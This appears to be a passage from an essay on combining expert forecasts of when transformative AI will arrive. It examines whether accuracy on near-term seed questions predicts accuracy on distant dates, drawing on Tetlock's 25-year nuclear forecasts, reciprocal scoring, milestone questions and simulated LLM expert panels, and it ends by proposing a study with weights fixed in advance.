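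How much a good score on the seed questions should count depends on how strongly accuracy on those questions correlates with accuracy on distant dates. If the correlation across experts is r, an expert who beats the panel's average by one standard deviation on the seed questions will beat it by about r standard deviations on the date. If r is 0.2, her lead shrinks by four-fifths. The classical model does not adjust for this and gives her the same weight whether she is forecasting next year or 2070. Nobody has measured r for AI arrival dates.

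There are good reasons to expect r to be above zero. Answering seed questions about AI takes some of the same knowledge as forecasting the arrival date, such as how much models improve with more computing power. Doing well on them also takes habits that should help at any time horizon, such as starting from a base rate and revising in proportion to the evidence. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a further argument that anyone who gives no weight at all to good forecasting records must be certain that some abrupt change has made those records worthless.

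Sarma and colleagues argue against using accuracy on near-term questions to weight forecasts of distant dates. They point out that no AGI forecast has resolved, that there is no basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or forecasting skill should count for more, and that calibration may not transfer between questions. A forecaster may be well calibrated on a short, precise question, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on the MMLU exam by 2025, but badly calibrated on a vague one about the distant future.

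These objections show that r is unknown, not that it is zero. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that short-term skill may not carry over, because debate in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not settle disagreements about AI risks. This is weak evidence, since two groups can keep disagreeing even when one is right. Equal weighting also relies on a guess about r. It is the better choice if r is so small that the scores would add more noise than information.

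### How the choice of seeds can choose the date

The organisers' choice of seed questions can also change the combined date, even when they base the weights on measured accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equal over all 38 resolved questions. If organisers had weighted people by their scores on the AI questions, the combined date for advanced AI would have moved towards the experts' 2046. If they had used the climate questions, it would have moved towards the superforecasters' 2060, and if they had used all 38, it would have fallen in between.

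Cooke advises taking seed questions from the experts' own field, which would favour questions about AI. But the arrival of transformative AI also depends on investment, regulation and war, and it is unclear whose field those belong to.

Two forecasts from people with good track records show why such a record may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant dates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4%. They define transformative AI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. To reach their estimate, they multiply the probabilities of ten steps, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

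| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depression all fail to stop it (five steps) | 38% | 0.4% |

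Sanders cites many results in forecasting competitions. He came first of about 1,000 people in forecasting US economic output in 2014, ninth in a geopolitical competition, and 15th in a technology tournament that about 10,000 people joined, though most did not stay active. Allyn-Feuer has no such record and instead cites public predictions that came true, including one in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be close to commercial use by 2021. He says some of his other predictions turned out less well, but doesn't list them.

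Samotsvety, which also selects its members by their forecasting records, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. An organiser who weighted people by tournament results would have reason to trust both forecasts, even though Samotsvety's probability is nearly 80 times that of the other forecast and is for a date 13 years earlier.

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Samotsvety defined AGI by a demanding version of the Turing test, which a system could pass without robots, low running costs or wide use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 24% chance to their first two steps, which are the closest to that standard. The rest of their forecast depends mainly on the third step, the cost of computation. A good record of forecasting elections or economic output is little help in judging whether 16% is right for that step. Accuracy on seed questions about chip prices and energy efficiency would be better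 evidence, and Sanders's doctoral research on semiconductors is more relevant than most of his tournament results.

### Ten questions, one surprise

As in calibration training, using only questions about AI can mislead, because the calibration score treats the questions as independent even though their outcomes depend on the same few developments.

Suppose Carla answers ten seed questions about the scores AI systems will reach by the end of the year. Four results are above her 95% values, and the other six are split evenly between her two middle bins, so her bin counts are (0, 3, 3, 4). Her relative entropy is:

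0.6 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = −0.243 + 0.832 = 0.588 (before rounding)

Multiplying by 20 gives 11.8, and her calibration score is about 0.008. With a cut-off of 0.05, she would get no weight.

But perhaps all four misses have one cause, such as a new training method that raised scores on every test. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated answers. If the correlation between any two of n answers is ρ, the n answers together carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten answers and a correlation of one-third, the equivalent number is 10/4 = 2.5. Multiplying Carla's relative entropy by 2 × 2.5 instead of 2 × 10 gives 2.94, and her calibration score rises to about 0.40.

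Her colleague David expected faster progress. All ten results fell within his 90% ranges, and his counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). If the questions are independent, his score is 0.55, or 67 times Carla's. If they are correlated enough to count as only 2.5 independent questions, his score is 0.91, a little over twice hers. With equal information scores, the same answers can therefore justify either excluding Carla or giving her about 30% of the weight, depending on the correlation assumed. These figures are only illustrative, because the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions and nobody knows the correlation in advance.

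The shared cause may also have made David look more skilled than he is. If the new method had not appeared, several of the results might have fallen below his ranges, and Carla might have received most of the weight.

Although the arrival of transformative AI depends on the same trend as the seed questions, weights based on those questions help only if they identify who will be right about later surprises. Everyone has seen the results by the time the organisers calculate the weights, so an expert who underestimated progress can respond by bringing her arrival date forward. If she does, reducing her weight too would count the same surprise twice.

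Organisers would learn more from ten questions that depend on different things, such as chip prices, robotics, companies' use of AI and new regulations, than from 30 about benchmark scores.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Direct evidence on long-range skill is scarce. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, studies of such forecasts have been hard to learn from, partly because many forecasts were too vague to score. The study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues is an exception. It uses precise probabilities that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scores them up to 25 years later.

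Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants, who were also highly educated.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
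| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |

These scores count the squared error for only one of the two outcomes, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than the others. Three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, did declare themselves nuclear powers. On average, the specialists gave them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists on borders had no advantage.

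*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up commentary by the same researchers, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Perfect discrimination scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, nuclear weapons specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For forecasts about borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

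The group with the better five-year forecasts of nuclear weapons therefore also stayed accurate for longer, and performance weighting depends on that pattern. But Tetlock and colleagues sorted people by specialism, not by early scores, whereas a panel's organisers would use scores to pick out individuals within a group of specialists.

The early and late forecasts also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone in the 1997 group who predicted this was right about Pakistan at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only three countries changed status, but the statistical test of the specialists' advantage (p < 0.001) mistakenly treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent, which counts the same event several times.

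Tetlock and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and acknowledge other limits. Participants had about a minute for each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

Their commentary takes up Treisman's explanation for the difference between the two subjects. He argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everybody knows them. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs known materials and skills, a motive, and leaders willing to put up with sanctions, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

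Like nuclear weapons, transformative AI depends on measurable inputs, which for AI include chips and electricity. But the countries in the study were trying to repeat something that others had already done. Transformative AI has no earlier arrivals for specialists to learn from, and nobody has a complete list of what it requires. The result on nuclear weapons is therefore a doubtful guide to AI.

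The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody did so in the first 25 years, so the specialists got better scores. But the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so giving the specialists more weight would hardly change those forecasts. An AI panel can easily check whether its better scorers give much the same arrival dates as everyone else. If they do, the organisers don't need to debate how to weight them.

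Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with an average of 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who give low probabilities to rare, drastic events score well in every period without one, whether or not their probabilities were right. Similarly, seed questions from a slow period in AI would favour people who expect a late arrival, and those from a fast period would favour people who expect an early one.

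### Predicting other forecasters

Since the true arrival date is not yet known, organisers have tried scoring forecasts against other targets. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which the target is the median forecast of another skilled group. If that median is m and a forecaster states q, her penalty could be (q − m)².

Forecasters can be scored on how closely they match another group's forecasts, which gives them a score in weeks instead of decades. In theory, a forecaster who believes the other group is accurate, and cannot coordinate with it, will do best by working out the true probability and expecting the others to reach it too. Organisers can test the method on questions that will soon resolve by randomly assigning some people to be paid for accuracy and others for matching another group, then comparing both sets of forecasts with what happened.

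A reciprocal score cannot detect an error that both groups share. If a second group had shared the superforecasters' median of 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad result, anyone who predicted 2.3% would have had a perfect reciprocal score, even though that forecast turned out badly wrong.

The method can also discourage people from stating an unusual view. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the chance is 40% but is sure the other group's median will be 2%. She is penalised 0.14 if she states her belief and nothing if she states 2%. Weights based on such scores would favour people who know what other forecasters think. For arrival dates, that could remove the well-informed dissenters whom performance weighting is supposed to find.

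### Milestones on the way

Another substitute is to score forecasts of earlier events that should bear on the arrival date. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their views the most.

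The same approach could work for arrival dates, but a milestone can shift the weights on two views only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose an organiser starts with equal weights on an early and a late view of AI, and the early view gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 while the late view gives it 30%. If the milestone happens, the early view becomes twice as likely as the late one, and its weight rises from 50% to 67%. If both views gave the milestone 60%, the weights would stay the same whatever happened. The case of Erdil and Lifland suggests that early and late views may give similar probabilities on many benchmark questions.

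Even questions on which people disagree more may be unlikely to change the weights much. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. An organiser who started with equal weights should raise the experts' weight to 90% if he does, but lower it only to 48% if he doesn't. Both groups thought the second outcome far more likely, so the question will probably leave the weights almost unchanged.

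Organisers can ask forecasters in advance how each possible outcome of a milestone would change their arrival date, then check whether they revise the date that way once the outcome is known. But until transformative AI arrives, there is no way to test whether the milestone is informative about the date.

### Panels of language models

Experts have time to answer only a limited number of seed questions, but language models could cheaply answer thousands. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes panels in which one model plays five experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarises the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts then revise their answers.

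They tested the panels' accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For two of these, they hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. The third followed the same pattern but covered three types of task. The panels gave a single round of estimates, without the summary and revision. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

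The panels were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals, but a forecast of an arrival date is mostly such a range.

The test is also much easier than forecasting an arrival date, because in most cases the panel could estimate the missing result from those of similar agents. On one benchmark, the panel's largest error was for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent in its examples, so the panel had to extrapolate, as anyone forecasting transformative AI must. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, the models' estimates agreed with the experts' on most quantities and differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts. This doesn't show which estimates were wrong, because the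 human panels were also least certain about those quantities.

Five personas played by one model also share its training data. If the model underestimates the pace of progress, all five probably will. Using several models would help only to the extent that their errors differ. Scoring a model on thousands of questions could measure its near-term accuracy very precisely, but r would be as unknown for models as it is for people.

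### A test with weights fixed in advance

*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) asks whether people who are well calibrated on forecasts up to five years ahead are also well calibrated on longer-range ones. A study could answer this by setting the forecasters' weights early and not changing them afterwards.

The organisers might recruit 200 people, half AI specialists and half generalists with good forecasting records, and have everyone answer every question. The questions would cover about 20 quantities that depend on different things. Some would be about AI, such as the price of computing power, the abilities of robots and the revenue of AI companies. Others would be about technologies such as batteries, gene sequencing and space launch, because there may not be 20 separate trends in AI alone.

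The seed questions would ask participants to forecast each quantity's value after six months and after a year. Participants would also forecast how much it would change from the end of the first year to the end of years three, six and eleven. Asking about later changes avoids the overlap in Tetlock's data, where one early event counted as a success at every horizon. All participants would also give a distribution for when transformative AI will arrive, using the same definition.

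After a year, the organisers would score the answers to the seed questions and publish four sets of weights. The first would use all the seed questions, the second only those about AI, and the third only those on other subjects. The fourth would average performance weights and equal weights. Participants would see the results and revise their longer-term forecasts, so that nobody lost weight for an error she had already corrected. The organisers would apply the published weights to the revised forecasts and compare each combined forecast with an equal-weighted one as the outcomes became known.

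The number of separate quantities matters more here than the number of people. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win on 15 or more of 20 independent quantities only about 2% of the time. If it really had an 80% chance of winning on each quantity, close to its rate in Colson and Cooke's tests, it would reach 15 wins about four times in five. With only eight quantities, it would need seven wins for similarly strong evidence, and at the same 80% chance would get them only half the time.

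If the study began in 2027, its first five-year results would come at the end of 2032, after some of the dates that forecasters now give for AGI. The 2022 tournament allows a faster, rougher test. The Forecasting Research Institute could set weights now from the 38 resolved questions, publish them, and test them on the questions that resolve in 2030, eight years after people made their forecasts. Participants could not have revised their forecasts in that time, and the AI questions among the 38 depend heavily on one another, so the weighted forecast could still win in 2030 because of one correct judgment about the speed of AI progress.
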